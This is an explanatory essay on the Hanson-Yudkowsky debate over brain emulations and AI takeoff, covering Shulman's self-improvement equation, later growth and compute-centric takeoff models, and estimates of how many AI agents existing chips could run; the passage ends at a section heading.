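Hanson argued about this in November 2008 with Carl Shulman, later Sandberg's co-author on software-limited takeoff, and with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected a single self-improving AI to leave everyone else behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts and comments. "Foom" was their word for very rapid self-improvement.

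### A race without a runaway winner

Hanson's post *Emulations Go Foom* follows the first em projects from their funding to their effect on the world economy. He expected dozens of groups to try once a project with a 1 per cent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within a decade, but eventually one would produce an em that was clearly sane and cooperative. Hanson could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he thought rivals could copy the successful approach and would be at most about a year behind.

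The leader would then try to make its em cheaper by leaving out parts of the simulation and checking that the em stayed sane. Hanson expected the cost to fall easily by several factors of ten, after which further savings would quickly become hard to find. A few insights might bring large gains, but most progress would come from many small improvements.

Some project would start selling ems once they cost much less than the workers they could replace. Regulators, customers and employers would need months or years to adjust. Meanwhile, information would leak, and the first team to make an em might not be the first to sell one or to make one very cheaply. The winners could earn trillions of dollars, and the leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the industrial revolution. But Hanson did not see how anyone could take over the world.

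Savings of this size are a large exception to the idea that em software hardly changes. A thousandfold saving equals about ten halvings of hardware prices, which take 20 years if prices halve every two years. Ems that found such a saving within months would outrun their hardware, at least for a while.

### Shulman's equation

On the same day, Shulman (2008) replied in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* that Hanson had overlooked what the leading project could do with its own ems. Once ems are cheap enough to sell, an emulated engineer costs the project less than a human one. The project can run that engineer at high speed until it has learned what it needs, then copy it many times. Computers therefore replace human experts as the scarce resource. A billion-dollar project might employ thousands of people, but with a large share of a nation's server farms it could run many millions of ems.

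Shulman described the result with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years that people and ems have spent on improving em design. The hardware base, h, is the amount of computing the project has, and he treats it as fixed in the short run. The efficiency level, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate:

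ds/dt = h × e(s)

The right-hand side is the number of ems at work, each of whom adds one researcher-year per year. Because efficiency depends on knowledge, every improvement increases the number of researchers looking for the next one.

Shulman did not say how efficiency depends on knowledge, and a reader beneath his post asked whether someone could explain the passage using equations. The simplest assumption is a power law:

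e = e₀ × (s/s₀)^k

Here s₀ and e₀ are the values when ems take over the research. The exponent k is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. It measures the returns to software research, which are often written r. If N is the number of ems at the start, the solution is:

s = s₀ × [1 + (1 − k)Nt/s₀]^(1/(1 − k)) when k is not 1

s = s₀ × exp(Nt/s₀) when k = 1

When k is below 1, efficiency keeps improving, but its percentage growth slows. When k is 1, efficiency doubles at regular intervals. When k is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the formula gives infinite efficiency at a finite time, s₀/((k − 1)N) after the start. Nothing physical can become infinitely efficient, so the formula must stop holding before then.

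### A million emulated engineers

Suppose people have already spent 50,000 researcher-years on emulation, and the project then gets enough hardware to run one million ems, all of whom work on making ems more efficient. Within 18 days, they would do as much research as everyone before them. The times in the table follow from the equation.

| Exponent k | First tenfold gain | Second tenfold gain | Third tenfold gain | First tenfold gain with a tenth of the hardware |
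|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 months | 9 years | 90 years | 9 years |
| 1 | 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 14 months |
| 2 | 12 days | 4 days | 30 hours | 4 months |

The exponent determines whether growth speeds up, holds steady or slows down, and the amount of hardware determines how fast this happens. Shulman gave hardware a larger role. He wrote that steady doubling needs a different relation between knowledge and efficiency for each amount of hardware, and that ten times as much hardware would turn steady growth into an immediate explosion. The first claim is true if the doubling time is fixed in advance. The second is misleading, because the amount of hardware, h, multiplies the whole right-hand side of his equation. Whatever the relation between knowledge and efficiency, ten times the hardware makes growth follow the same path ten times as fast, but it cannot turn slowing growth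 into accelerating growth.

Even so, faster progress could decide a race. If rivals are a year behind and k is 0.5, a leader with hardware for a million ems gets its first tenfold gain just before they catch up. With a tenth of the hardware, the same gain would take nine years.

Much of the speed comes from the size of the workforce rather than from feedback. At k = 1, a team of 5,000 people would need 90 years to make ems ten times as efficient. A million ems would do it 200 times faster, in five and a half months, if their number stayed fixed. Feedback cuts that to six weeks, a further speedup of only about four times over the first tenfold gain.

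Shulman also argued that people would still be making substantial progress when ems took over, because such progress would have made ems affordable. The rate of progress would depend on the exponent k. If those 5,000 people had worked for ten years, an eleventh year would add 10 per cent to cumulative research, and efficiency would rise that year by about 5 per cent if k were 0.5, 10 per cent if it were 1 and 21 per cent if it were 2. Outsiders who knew the project's record could therefore estimate k roughly before the ems started work, but the estimate might mislead them, since much of the early research would have gone into making an em work at all.

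If hardware also keeps growing, k determines whether growth in the number of emulated researchers still depends on hardware growth. For k below 1, their number eventually grows 1/(1 − k) times as fast as the hardware base. At k = 0.5, a hardware base that doubles every two years supports a research population that doubles every year. The population grows faster than its hardware, but its growth would still stall if the hardware stopped growing. Once k reaches 1, the population could keep growing without more hardware.

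### What it costs to use your own ems

Hanson replied that Shulman had made a basic economic mistake. A firm with a profitable product becomes rich, but its wealth gives it no special advantage in finding the next product, since others with money can also invest in research. Yudkowsky objected that the firm with the cheapest ems would also get the cheapest research.

Hanson's answer relied on opportunity cost. Suppose an em costs $20,000 a year to run and would earn $100,000 a year if rented out. An owner who uses it for research gives up that $100,000, which is also what a rival would pay to rent it. Yudkowsky replied that the leader still gets its ems wholesale while others pay retail, and that this advantage compounds. Hanson answered that if buying from oneself were so valuable, firms would join large cooperatives to do it, but that conglomerates usually become more efficient when they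 break up.

James Miller, an economist who also took part, added that a rival with good long-term prospects could borrow whatever it needed. Shulman agreed only if lenders could rely on contracts and property rights, and if the rival could approach them without prompting a government to seize the project.

Hanson's argument holds in a market where anyone can rent an em, but before the first sale, rivals cannot rent one at any price. They could offer a million people $100,000 a year each, or $100 billion in total, and still not find a million who understood emulation. The leader could get that many by copying ems who did. Hanson also expected customers to need months or years to accept ems, which weakens his argument. Until customers accepted them, the leader could not rent out a million ems at anything like $100,000 each, so it would give up little by keeping them on research.

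The leader would still have to pay for their computers, at $20 billion a year in this example. Shulman suggested that a government could assign the machines. He also suggested that a private project might sell music, games and books made by fast ems without revealing who had made them, or win over a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who had server farms. These plans are more speculative than his equation, and a project that needed a large part of a country's computers would be hard to hide.

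### Would the secret hold?

Hanson thought leads had shrunk over history because information had become easier to share. Humans gained an enormous lead over chimpanzees, who could not copy what humans learned. Farmers and industrialists gained much smaller leads because their neighbours could imitate them. An em design would leak too, through employees, suppliers and customers.

Shulman pointed out that companies and armies often keep secrets for months or longer, especially when the people involved support the organisation's aims. The Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union partly because some of its scientists sympathised with communism, but it was better at keeping secrets from Germany. An em project could scan a few loyal people, test their copies exhaustively and regularly replace them with earlier saved versions. Hanson doubted that this would work, because twins fight, ideological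 movements split, and a project seeking profit would choose people for their earning power rather than their loyalty.

Shulman later argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related ems whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups would presumably leak less, but selection takes time, and the project needs to keep its secret from the start. Speed also makes loyalty harder to maintain, because an em running at 1,000 times human speed would have 1,000 years to change its mind in one calendar year. The project could avoid this by repeatedly replacing the em, but it would lose whatever the em had not written down.

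Hanson's other reason to expect small leads was that useful technology usually needs thousands of small insights from a large community. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team invented the computer mouse and a working hypertext system in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted to use better tools to invent still better ones, yet his team did not become radically productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had sped up only a small part of his team's work, because they made text easier to edit but did not improve the brains doing the thinking.

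A million ems would be a large community by themselves, though a secret project would have no outside customers to point out flaws in its ems. Small improvements can also add up quickly. A thousand savings of 1 per cent each, if they multiply, make an em about 23,000 times as efficient. Hanson's expectation of slow progress therefore depends more on how quickly improvements get harder to find than on how large each one is.

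### Cutting corners without understanding the mind

Yudkowsky doubted that engineers could make an em thousands of times cheaper without understanding it well enough to write an AI from scratch. He could accept that someone might emulate a whole bird, but he thought it a much stronger claim that they could make the emulated bird several orders of magnitude more efficient without knowing how a bird works. He added that any technology able to make ems that much cheaper without driving them insane could also upgrade their minds, so they would not remain ordinary people running on computers.

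Hanson answered that he was comparing later ems with a first em that would probably include far too much detail. By the 2008 roadmap's figures, a model of the electrical behaviour within each cell needs 10,000 times as much computation as a model of neurons that send spikes. If the first em used the detailed model and the simpler one was good enough, engineers could eliminate most of the extra computation by trial and error, removing a feature, running the em and checking whether it could still do its job. This requires no more understanding of the mind than porting the brain did.

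Hanson's answer makes large savings plausible, but it implies that once the model contains only the details that matter, further savings would require reorganising the mind itself. In a later post, Yudkowsky gave reasons to think this would be hard, calling the brain undocumented "spaghetti code" that nobody had designed for upgrading or for running efficiently on modern processors. So the exponent could start high, while researchers trim needless detail, and then fall sharply. If the first em already used the simplest adequate model of a neuron, the easy savings might be small.

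Shulman thought ems could also get past the limit by writing a better AI that was not a copy of anyone. They could study for the equivalent of a hundred years in eight hours, split into a million fast copies, and use what they learned from experiments on emulated brains. If they succeeded, their own software would no longer limit how much work the hardware could do. Hanson's post deliberately left out other kinds of machine intelligence. In *The Age of Em*, he assumed that AI built by other methods would be less than halfway to human-level abilities when ems arrived, so demand for em labour would last for a substantial period. Progress in learned AI systems has since made that assumption hard to defend.

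### Researchers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky also considered whether ems could speed up hardware progress. His model assumes that chip designers, and the rest of the economy, run on the chips they make. Computing speed doubles after every 18 months of the researchers' own experience. Once their computers are twice as fast, the next 18 months of experience take nine calendar months, and the 18 months after that take four and a half. Counted in these steps, all the doublings fit into three years. In suitable units, the model is:

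dy/dt = e^y

Here y is the time the researchers have experienced, t is calendar time, and e is the mathematical constant, not Shulman's efficiency level. y reaches infinity at a finite date, as in Shulman's equation with k above 1.

The model distinguishes researchers who use faster computers from researchers who run on them. Yudkowsky guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future, but not the designs for those computers, might shorten the hardware doubling time from 18 months to 17. If the engineers ran on chips six doublings ahead, they would think 64 times as fast.

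He did not think the scenario was realistic. It assumes that robots and sensors speed up as fast as chips do, and he wrote that if they did not, their slower progress would become the limit. Hanson objected that the model leaves out things that even the simplest growth models include, and that improvements in an economy can reinforce one another without its growth accelerating.

These objections are strong for hardware. A better chip design has no effect until a factory has made the chips, and fast thinking hardly shortens manufacturing time. More efficient em software, however, can run on existing machines as soon as it is ready. Ems are therefore much more likely to outrun their hardware through Shulman's feedback than through Yudkowsky's. Shulman's assumption that hardware stays fixed is also reasonable for a process that lasts a few months.

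### What a larger workforce cannot hurry

Shulman's equation treats a million researchers working for one year as equal to one researcher working for a million years. Real research can't be divided so easily among researchers, as Shulman and Sandberg argued two years later.

Suppose research output rises only with the square root of the number of researchers working at once. Knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to the square root of h × e. Growth speeds up only if k is above 2, not just above 1, and ten times as much hardware makes progress only about three times as fast.

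Ems can avoid some of this loss by running faster instead of in greater numbers. On the same hardware, 1,000 ems at 1,000 times human speed would each do 1,000 years of uninterrupted thinking in a calendar year, which no member of a large human team could do.

Tests would still take time. Checking whether a cheaper em stays sane for ten subjective years requires running it for all ten, which takes nearly four days at 1,000 times human speed. In the example with k = 2, the first tenfold gain takes 12 days, which leaves time for only three such tests in a row. The tests would also occupy machines that could otherwise run researchers. Shorter tests might miss slow mental damage, which could then spread to every copy.

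Some steps may not speed up at all. Kaj Sotala, who summarised the debate for the book, compared this kind of limit to Amdahl's law in computing. If a fraction f of the work becomes n times as fast and the rest does not change, the whole job speeds up by a factor of:

1 / [(1 − f) + f/n]

A million ems provide 200 times as much labour as 5,000 people. If 95 per cent of the project speeds up 200-fold, but the other 5 per cent is laboratory work on brain tissue or waiting for equipment and doesn't speed up, the whole project becomes only 18 times as fast. Trimming an existing em might need very little laboratory work, but finding out why a trimmed em fails could need a lot.

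### How long a head start would last

Hanson's conclusion that no project would pull far ahead depends partly on whether the leader would rent out its ems or keep them, whether rivals could raise money and how long a design would stay secret. Economics can help to settle these questions. The conclusion also depends on how quickly savings become harder to find, which economics cannot settle.

Suppose rivals start a year after the leader with the same hardware and the same initial design. If k is 0.5, the leader's ems are 11 times as efficient as the rivals' on the day the rivals start. A year later they are less than twice as efficient, and after ten years they are only 10 per cent more efficient. If k is 1, the ratio never shrinks, so even a six-week head start gives a permanent tenfold advantage. If k is 2, the leader reaches whatever limit physics sets before the rivals have begun. Leaks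 would help the rivals in every case, but most when k is high, because without leaks the rivals could not catch up until the leader ran out of improvements.

Nobody can measure the exponent directly because no ems exist. Researchers have estimated the returns to AI software research, but those estimates come from programs that people wrote and can rewrite, so they are weak evidence about the returns to reducing the computation a copied brain needs.

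Shulman's scenario fits Hanson's own expectations better than Hanson allowed. Suppose that, at k = 1, the hardware needed per em can be cut a thousandfold but no further. A million ems would find that saving in about 18 weeks if they didn't have to wait for tests, and the leader could then run a billion ems on the same machines. Rivals a year behind would not have any ems for another eight months, during which the leader would have about as many workers as a very large country. The rivals could eventually find the same savings, and growth everywhere would then depend on hardware again.

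## How the emulation economy entered later models of AI takeoff

Few later writers on takeoff expected ems to arrive before other human-level machines, but many used parts of Hanson's argument. Economists adopted his condition for when machine workers pay for themselves, and writers on superintelligence used ems as a comparison case. Other views of AI as limited by hardware come from older comparisons between computers and brains, and draw little on his work.

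### Faster growth or smarter minds

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) distinguishes Hanson's 1998 formula from an "intelligence explosion". The statistician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that a machine smarter than any human could set off such an explosion by designing a still better machine. Yudkowsky points out that Hanson's equations include no agent smarter than existing people, and so treats the result as an economic speed-up. He also says that Hanson's economy doubles on the order of months, which slightly overstates its speed, since the doubling time in Hanson's main calculation is 18 months.

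Yudkowsky compared views of self-improvement using the multiplication factor of a nuclear reactor, which is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if the factor is below one and grows if it is above one. For a machine intelligence, the corresponding factor is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. If it is far above one, a single AI soon gets far ahead of everyone else. If it is slightly above one, the result is what he calls "intelligence combustion", in which most progress comes from the whole world economy and growth speeds up gradually as AI labour gets cheaper. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

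The reactor also illustrates why delays matter. The first one, built in Chicago in 1942, had a neutron multiplication factor of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It doubled that slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged late. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached the same factor, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can reinvest its gains quickly, without waiting for new chip factories.

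In an em economy, nearly every round of reinvestment has to wait for factories to make more hardware, so returns on reinvestment could be high while growth stayed slow enough to follow. A single factor cannot represent both high returns and slow growth, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that his scenarios combine several independent quantities into one.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) models the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort put into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. A hardware overhang makes improvement easier, because the software's owners can add computers once it works. Bostrom draws on Hanson's account of copying and falling wages to describe the economics of a world with many competing machine minds.

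Bostrom also considered whether people should develop ems before AI. One possible advantage was a slower takeoff, since ems would need so much computing power that little would be left over, much as Shulman and Sandberg had argued in 2010. But he expected an em society to go on to develop other kinds of AI. Humanity would then face two dangerous transitions instead of one, and the second could still be fast even if the first began gradually.

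### What economists took from Hanson

The clearest borrowing is in the 2025 revision of Trammell and Korinek's survey. They cite Hanson's growth paper as one inspiration for this equation:

Y = A (zK)^α (L + θ(1 − z)K)^(1 − α)

Y is output, A is technology, K is capital and L is human labour. Investors use a fraction z of the capital as ordinary equipment and turn the rest into robots. Each unit of capital spent on robots does as much work as θ people, so a robot that replaces one person costs 1/θ. Investors start building robots when:

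K/L > (1/θ) × α/(1 − α)

The left-hand side is capital per worker. As it rises, human labour becomes scarcer relative to equipment. Eventually another robot adds more to output than another piece of equipment, even if robots have not become cheaper or better.

Erdil and Besiroglu, for example, put US capital at $70 trillion and the US workforce at 165 million, or about $424,000 of capital per worker. If capital earns a third of income (α = 1/3), a machine worker becomes profitable once it costs less than about $850,000. Doubling the capital per worker doubles that threshold. The true threshold for ems would be lower, because computers lose value faster than most equipment.

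In Hanson's version, rising wages and falling computer prices together cause the crossover. Trammell and Korinek show that rising wages alone are enough, as long as machines that can do all work can be built at some price. Cheaper hardware makes the crossover happen sooner, and a pause in hardware progress would only delay it.

Their overall conclusion is closer to Hanson's position than Yudkowsky's. Automating production, so that machines can make more machines, raises growth dramatically in almost all the models they review. Automating research speeds this up, but may not cause it alone. Korinek has since emphasised research more. He now leads research at the AI company Anthropic and warns that fully automated AI research could trigger a growth explosion within three years, according to Cole's *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (2026).

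Erdil and Besiroglu begin their review of earlier estimates with Hanson's result, but credit Holden Karnofsky with the argument that a fast-growing digital workforce could greatly expand output. Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote a series of blog essays in 2021. *The Duplicator* describes a hypothetical machine that instantly copies people. In this scenario, more people have more ideas, the ideas produce more resources, and the resources make more copies possible. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* replaces the machine with software people much like ems, and refers readers to *The Age of Em*.

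In Karnofsky's loop, copies speed up growth partly by inventing things, whereas in Hanson's main model technology improves at a fixed rate regardless of the number of workers. Erdil and Besiroglu treat growth through new ideas and growth through investment alone as separate arguments, and think the chance of explosive growth by the end of the century is about even.

Karnofsky then argued that AI systems that automated scientific and technological work could drive the loop much as digital people would, even if the systems were nothing like human minds. This extended the copying argument from the em scenario to learned AI.

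### Counting operations in the brain

Many hardware-based forecasts of AI have a different ancestor. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with brains in *Mind Children* (1988), six years before Hanson's first essay on ems, and revised the estimate in a 1998 article, *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*

Moravec started with the retina, which detects edges and motion in an image. Based on programs engineers had written to do similar work, he estimated that this takes about a billion instructions a second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina. Rounding up, he multiplied by 100,000 and got 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain. He expected cheap computers to reach this level in the 2020s.

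Moravec forecast when machines could match people, whereas Hanson's growth model describes what happens to the economy afterwards. Moravec also assumed that programmers would find suitable software at about the time the hardware became available. Hanson did not need that assumption, because ems get their software from brains. But emulation needs much more hardware. The 2008 roadmap's estimate for a brain model with spiking neurons is 10,000 times Moravec's.

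Open Philanthropy later paid for more careful versions of the comparison. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith reviewed several methods, including Moravec's, and gave 10^15 operations a second as his best guess. Erdil and Besiroglu use this number to estimate the cost of a machine worker, so their paper combines the brain comparison with the kind of growth economics Hanson used. Also in 2020, Cotra used estimates of the brain's computing power to forecast how much computation it would take to train an AI able to transform the economy. Brain comparisons are still in use. The Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *How Close Are We to AGI*, in which Erdil discussed Epoch AI's GATE model, also covered what the brain's efficiency implies about the requirements for human-level AI.

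### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), another Open Philanthropy report, builds on Cotra's work to give a full model of takeoff. Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. His median estimate was about three years. He thought AI far beyond human ability would probably follow within another year, unless people deliberately slowed down.

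In the model, an AI system's capabilities depend on the effective compute used to train it, which is the product of spending, hardware price-performance and software efficiency. Each task has a training requirement, and AI can take over the task once the largest training run exceeds that requirement, if there is also enough hardware to run the trained system. The length of takeoff therefore depends on how much more effective compute the hardest tasks need than the easier ones, and on how quickly developers can supply it. Davidson guessed that going from 20 to 100 per cent of tasks would take roughly 10,000 times as much effective compute.

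The table shows how long crossing a gap of that size would take at steady rates. The rates are invented, except for the halving of hardware prices every two years, which Hanson assumed.

| What improves | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to grow 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware prices only | 1.4 times | 27 years |
| Software efficiency also doubles every year | 2.8 times | 9 years |
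| Spending also triples every year | 8.5 times | 4.3 years |
| Automated research raises software gains to tenfold a year | 42 times | 2.5 years |

In practice, the rates would change during a takeoff. In Davidson's model, AI that can do some tasks adds to output and helps with research on both chips and software. Better chips and software then allow larger training runs, which automate more tasks. Investors also spend more once AI looks valuable, though they cannot keep tripling their budgets for long. Tasks that AI cannot yet do limit the gains from automating the others, so the feedback is weak at first and strengthens as fewer tasks are left to humans.

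Parts of Davidson's model closely match the em economy. The number of AI workers equals the available hardware divided by the hardware each worker needs, as with ems. Hardware progress responds to growth, as in Hanson's version with learning by doing. The software part works like Shulman's 2008 equation, since better software lets the same machines run more researchers. These similarities don't prove that Davidson took the ideas from the em literature, because general growth theory leads to similar equations.

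Hanson's and Davidson's models differ most in what extra computing makes possible. Hanson's em firms use new machines to run more or faster copies, each of which remains about as able as the person scanned. In Davidson's model, extra computing also produces AI systems that can do new kinds of work. Takeoff can therefore begin while machines do only a fifth of cognitive tasks, and an outside observer would need to track spending and software as well as hardware prices.

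Later models change important parts of Davidson's, but none has replaced it. In 2025, Davidson and colleagues at Forethought studied the narrower question of how far software could improve while the stock of computers stayed fixed. GATE calculates how much investors would choose to spend, whereas Davidson's model relied largely on assumed spending trends. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases its 2026 forecasts mainly on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Task length is direct evidence about learned AI, unlike estimates of the brain's computing power.

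### Hanson on learned AI

Hanson never accepted that learned AI would take off suddenly. *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, the introduction to a podcast interview, lists posts he wrote on AI risk between 2009 and 2022. In one of them, *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), he mocked the hope for a general theory of intelligence by imagining a general theory of "betterness" that would improve everything at once. He thought intelligence was a name for many abilities that people have to improve separately.

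In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Robin Hanson returned to his 2008 argument that technology advances mostly in small steps. He calls progress lumpy if a large part of it arrives in a single advance. Part of his evidence that AI progress is not unusually lumpy was that citations are distributed among papers in much the same way across academic fields, which suggests that AI research does not depend unusually heavily on a few great discoveries.

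Citations are a rather indirect measure, since they reflect how useful other researchers found a paper and only weakly indicate how much it improved a working system. Hanson's argument also combines the claim that progress would be fairly continuous with the claim that AI involves many separate abilities that each need their own improvements. One could be true without the other. Large language models improved at many kinds of work by using the same general method with more computing power and data, which fits the first claim but not the second.

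Hanson's 2023 essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* puts the chance of a sudden takeoff that ends badly at well below 1 per cent. He reasons that very lumpy advances, broad advances that improve many abilities, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are each rare. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the first two probably go together, since a system able to improve itself would also advance quickly. For example, if each occurs one time in ten, independently, all three coincide one time in 1,000. If half of all broad advances are also very lumpy, all three coincide one time in 200, which is still unlikely but five times as likely as before.

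Hanson therefore advised waiting. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he said it was too early to put much effort into AI risk, because people would understand the problem better later and could use the resources elsewhere in the meantime. Waiting is sensible if takeoff gives years of warning, as a hardware-paced one would, but it is a poor plan if the last thing needed is an insight.

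Robin Hanson did take sudden job losses seriously. In *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, he proposes splitting assets such as index funds into two claims. One pays if, for example, labour force participation falls from above 35 per cent to below 10 per cent in under ten years, and the other pays if it doesn't. If the first claim cost ten cents per dollar of assets, a worker could spend $1,000 and receive $10,000 worth of index funds if the jobs disappeared. The claim would pay whether ems or learned AI took the jobs.

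It is less clear whether Hanson still expects ems first. He did when he wrote *The Age of Em*, because he had asked AI researchers how far their own specialities had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years, and most answered 5 to 10 per cent. At that pace, the whole distance would take two to four centuries, whereas he expected cheap ems within about a century. This estimate assumes steady progress, but learned AI has since advanced much faster than those answers implied.

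By 2023 Hanson was less specific. In the summary of his views quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expected the next great change in growth "sometime in the next few centuries". He thought AI was its most likely cause, perhaps as ems or in more alien forms.

Hanson is still interested in ems. *Our Future*, a collection of his posts, includes one called *Why Age of Em Will Happen*. In a 2023 workshop talk, *What If Cheap Emulations*, he assumed ems were affordable and used supply and demand to work out the consequences. He spoke about *The Age of Em* again at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico in 2026. But this continued interest is weak evidence that he still expects ems to arrive before other human-level machines, because he can analyze the effects of cheap ems without assuming that order.

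## How copying a trained AI model differs from copying an emulation

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called parameters, which its developer adjusts during training. Anyone with the file and suitable chips can run another copy with the same abilities, which is why Karnofsky could extend the copying argument from digital people to learned AI. But trained models use hardware very differently from ems, and this affects almost every step of Hanson's argument.

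| | Em | Learned AI system |
|---|---|---|
| First copy | A brain scan, cell models and a computer big enough to run them | A training run on a large cluster of chips |
| Each further copy | Another computer of the same size | A tiny fraction of the training cluster |
| What extra hardware buys | More ems or faster ones | More copies, faster copies or more capable ones |
| Computation for a given piece of work | Nearly constant once engineers have trimmed the model | Falls severalfold a year |
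| What a copy replaces | A whole worker | So far, some of a worker's tasks |

Copies of a trained model may also learn from one another more easily than ems can. Two ems that have learned different things cannot merge, but a developer can train a single model on the experience of many copies and send the result to all of them. Epoch AI suggested in October 2025 that millions of AI workers sharing knowledge this way could learn much faster than people.

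### What a training run leaves behind

Two rules of thumb connect the cost of making a language model with the cost of using it. Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data:

training ≈ 6ND operations

running ≈ 2N operations per token

When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which gives 2N. Training must also work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much computation again. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. N then counts only the ones in use.)

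A cluster that finishes training in time T performs 6ND/T operations a second. Afterwards the same cluster can produce:

(6ND/T) ÷ 2N = 3D/T tokens per second

Model size cancels out because a larger model needs proportionally more computation both to train and to run. If D is 15 trillion tokens and T is 100 days, the cluster can produce about 5 million tokens a second, enough to run about 100,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each.

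This assumes that chips work as efficiently when generating text as when training models. But during generation, chips leave much of their arithmetic capacity idle while they fetch parameters and earlier text from memory. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI gets only 5 to 30 per cent of its chips' peak speed when running models. If training ran at 40 per cent of peak and generation at 10 per cent, the number of copies would fall from 100,000 to 25,000.

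The calculation also leaves out the tokens a copy reads. This matters most for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. More than 85 per cent of the tokens agents used there came from stored earlier text. Reusing stored text takes little computation but occupies memory, which is scarce.

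Reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, adds training computation that the 6ND estimate leaves out. If this doubles the total computation, a developer who still wants to finish in 100 days needs twice as many chips, which can later run twice as many copies. A developer who keeps the same chips and trains for longer can still run only 100,000 copies.

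Long reasoning reduces how many tasks the cluster can finish. If a model writes ten times as many tokens before answering, 100,000 copies finish only as many tasks as 10,000 copies would without the extra reasoning.

If the first emulation fills the largest computer its makers can afford, they cannot run a second, because making an emulation leaves no idle training cluster to run it on. Training an AI model does leave a cluster free to run copies, even when hardware is the limit. Shulman and Sandberg's argument that a hardware-limited takeoff starts with few copies therefore does not apply to most learned systems.

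The hardware-paced model could still apply if the first human-level AI needed enormous computation for each task. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model on a set of visual puzzles. If each piece of work took 1,000 times as much computation as in the example, the training cluster could do the work of only 100 copies instead of 100,000.

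### How many AI workers could existing chips run?

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million "digital workers". It started with the number of chips OpenAI was thought to use for running models, roughly 480,000 H100 equivalents, and combined this with usage data to get about 19 trillion tokens a day.

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many workers 19 trillion tokens could replace. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so the tokens would equal 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a software task that took a person an hour, so the same tokens could replace only 2.4 million to 24 million workers. The combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

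The same hardware could run far fewer workers if each needed as much computation as the brain is estimated to need. At 10^15 operations a second per worker, the figure Erdil and Besiroglu used, it could run about 100,000. At Schons's estimate of 10^19, it could run about a dozen ems.

Another rough estimate is closer to Epoch AI's. The blogger caseymilkweed, in *Compute as People*, calculated that half an hour on an H100 could replace an hour of expert labour. An H100 running all day would then do six eight-hour days of work, while Epoch AI's median implies about 15 such days. Both estimates cover only tasks AI can already do and rely on tests of software work, where AI is unusually strong.

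By October 2026 Epoch AI was estimating how many chips manufacturers would ship through 2027. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, based their estimate on expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component in shortest supply. They then multiplied the number of chips by the number of agents each could run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 million to 171 million agents using the best models.

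Each agent in this count is one continuously running session of a model. Because agents can run through nights and weekends, they could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents. Li and Bye compare only hours worked. Delays in building data centres could also hold up some of the chips.

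The capacity to run AI agents has recently grown faster than the number of operations chips can perform. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares all the AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold by a year later. Their capacity for 8-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI, grew 2.6-fold, while their estimated capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. Newer chips have more memory and exchange data faster, which helps with long stored texts.

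These estimates describe what the hardware should be able to do. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Li's work, says that a check with the model Kimi K3 achieved only about half the estimated throughput on Nvidia's GB300 chip. It also says that Epoch AI expects capacity growth to slow because the next generation of Nvidia chips should bring a smaller improvement.

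Developers can also run copies on chips that other companies own. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025, according to Epoch AI. With all of it, they could have run about three to five times as many copies. In May 2026 Epoch AI warned that the leading companies could acquire much of the rest within a few years. After that, their capacity could grow only about as fast as the world's total, much as an em economy's growth would be limited by how fast its factories could build hardware.

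### When more hardware makes better workers

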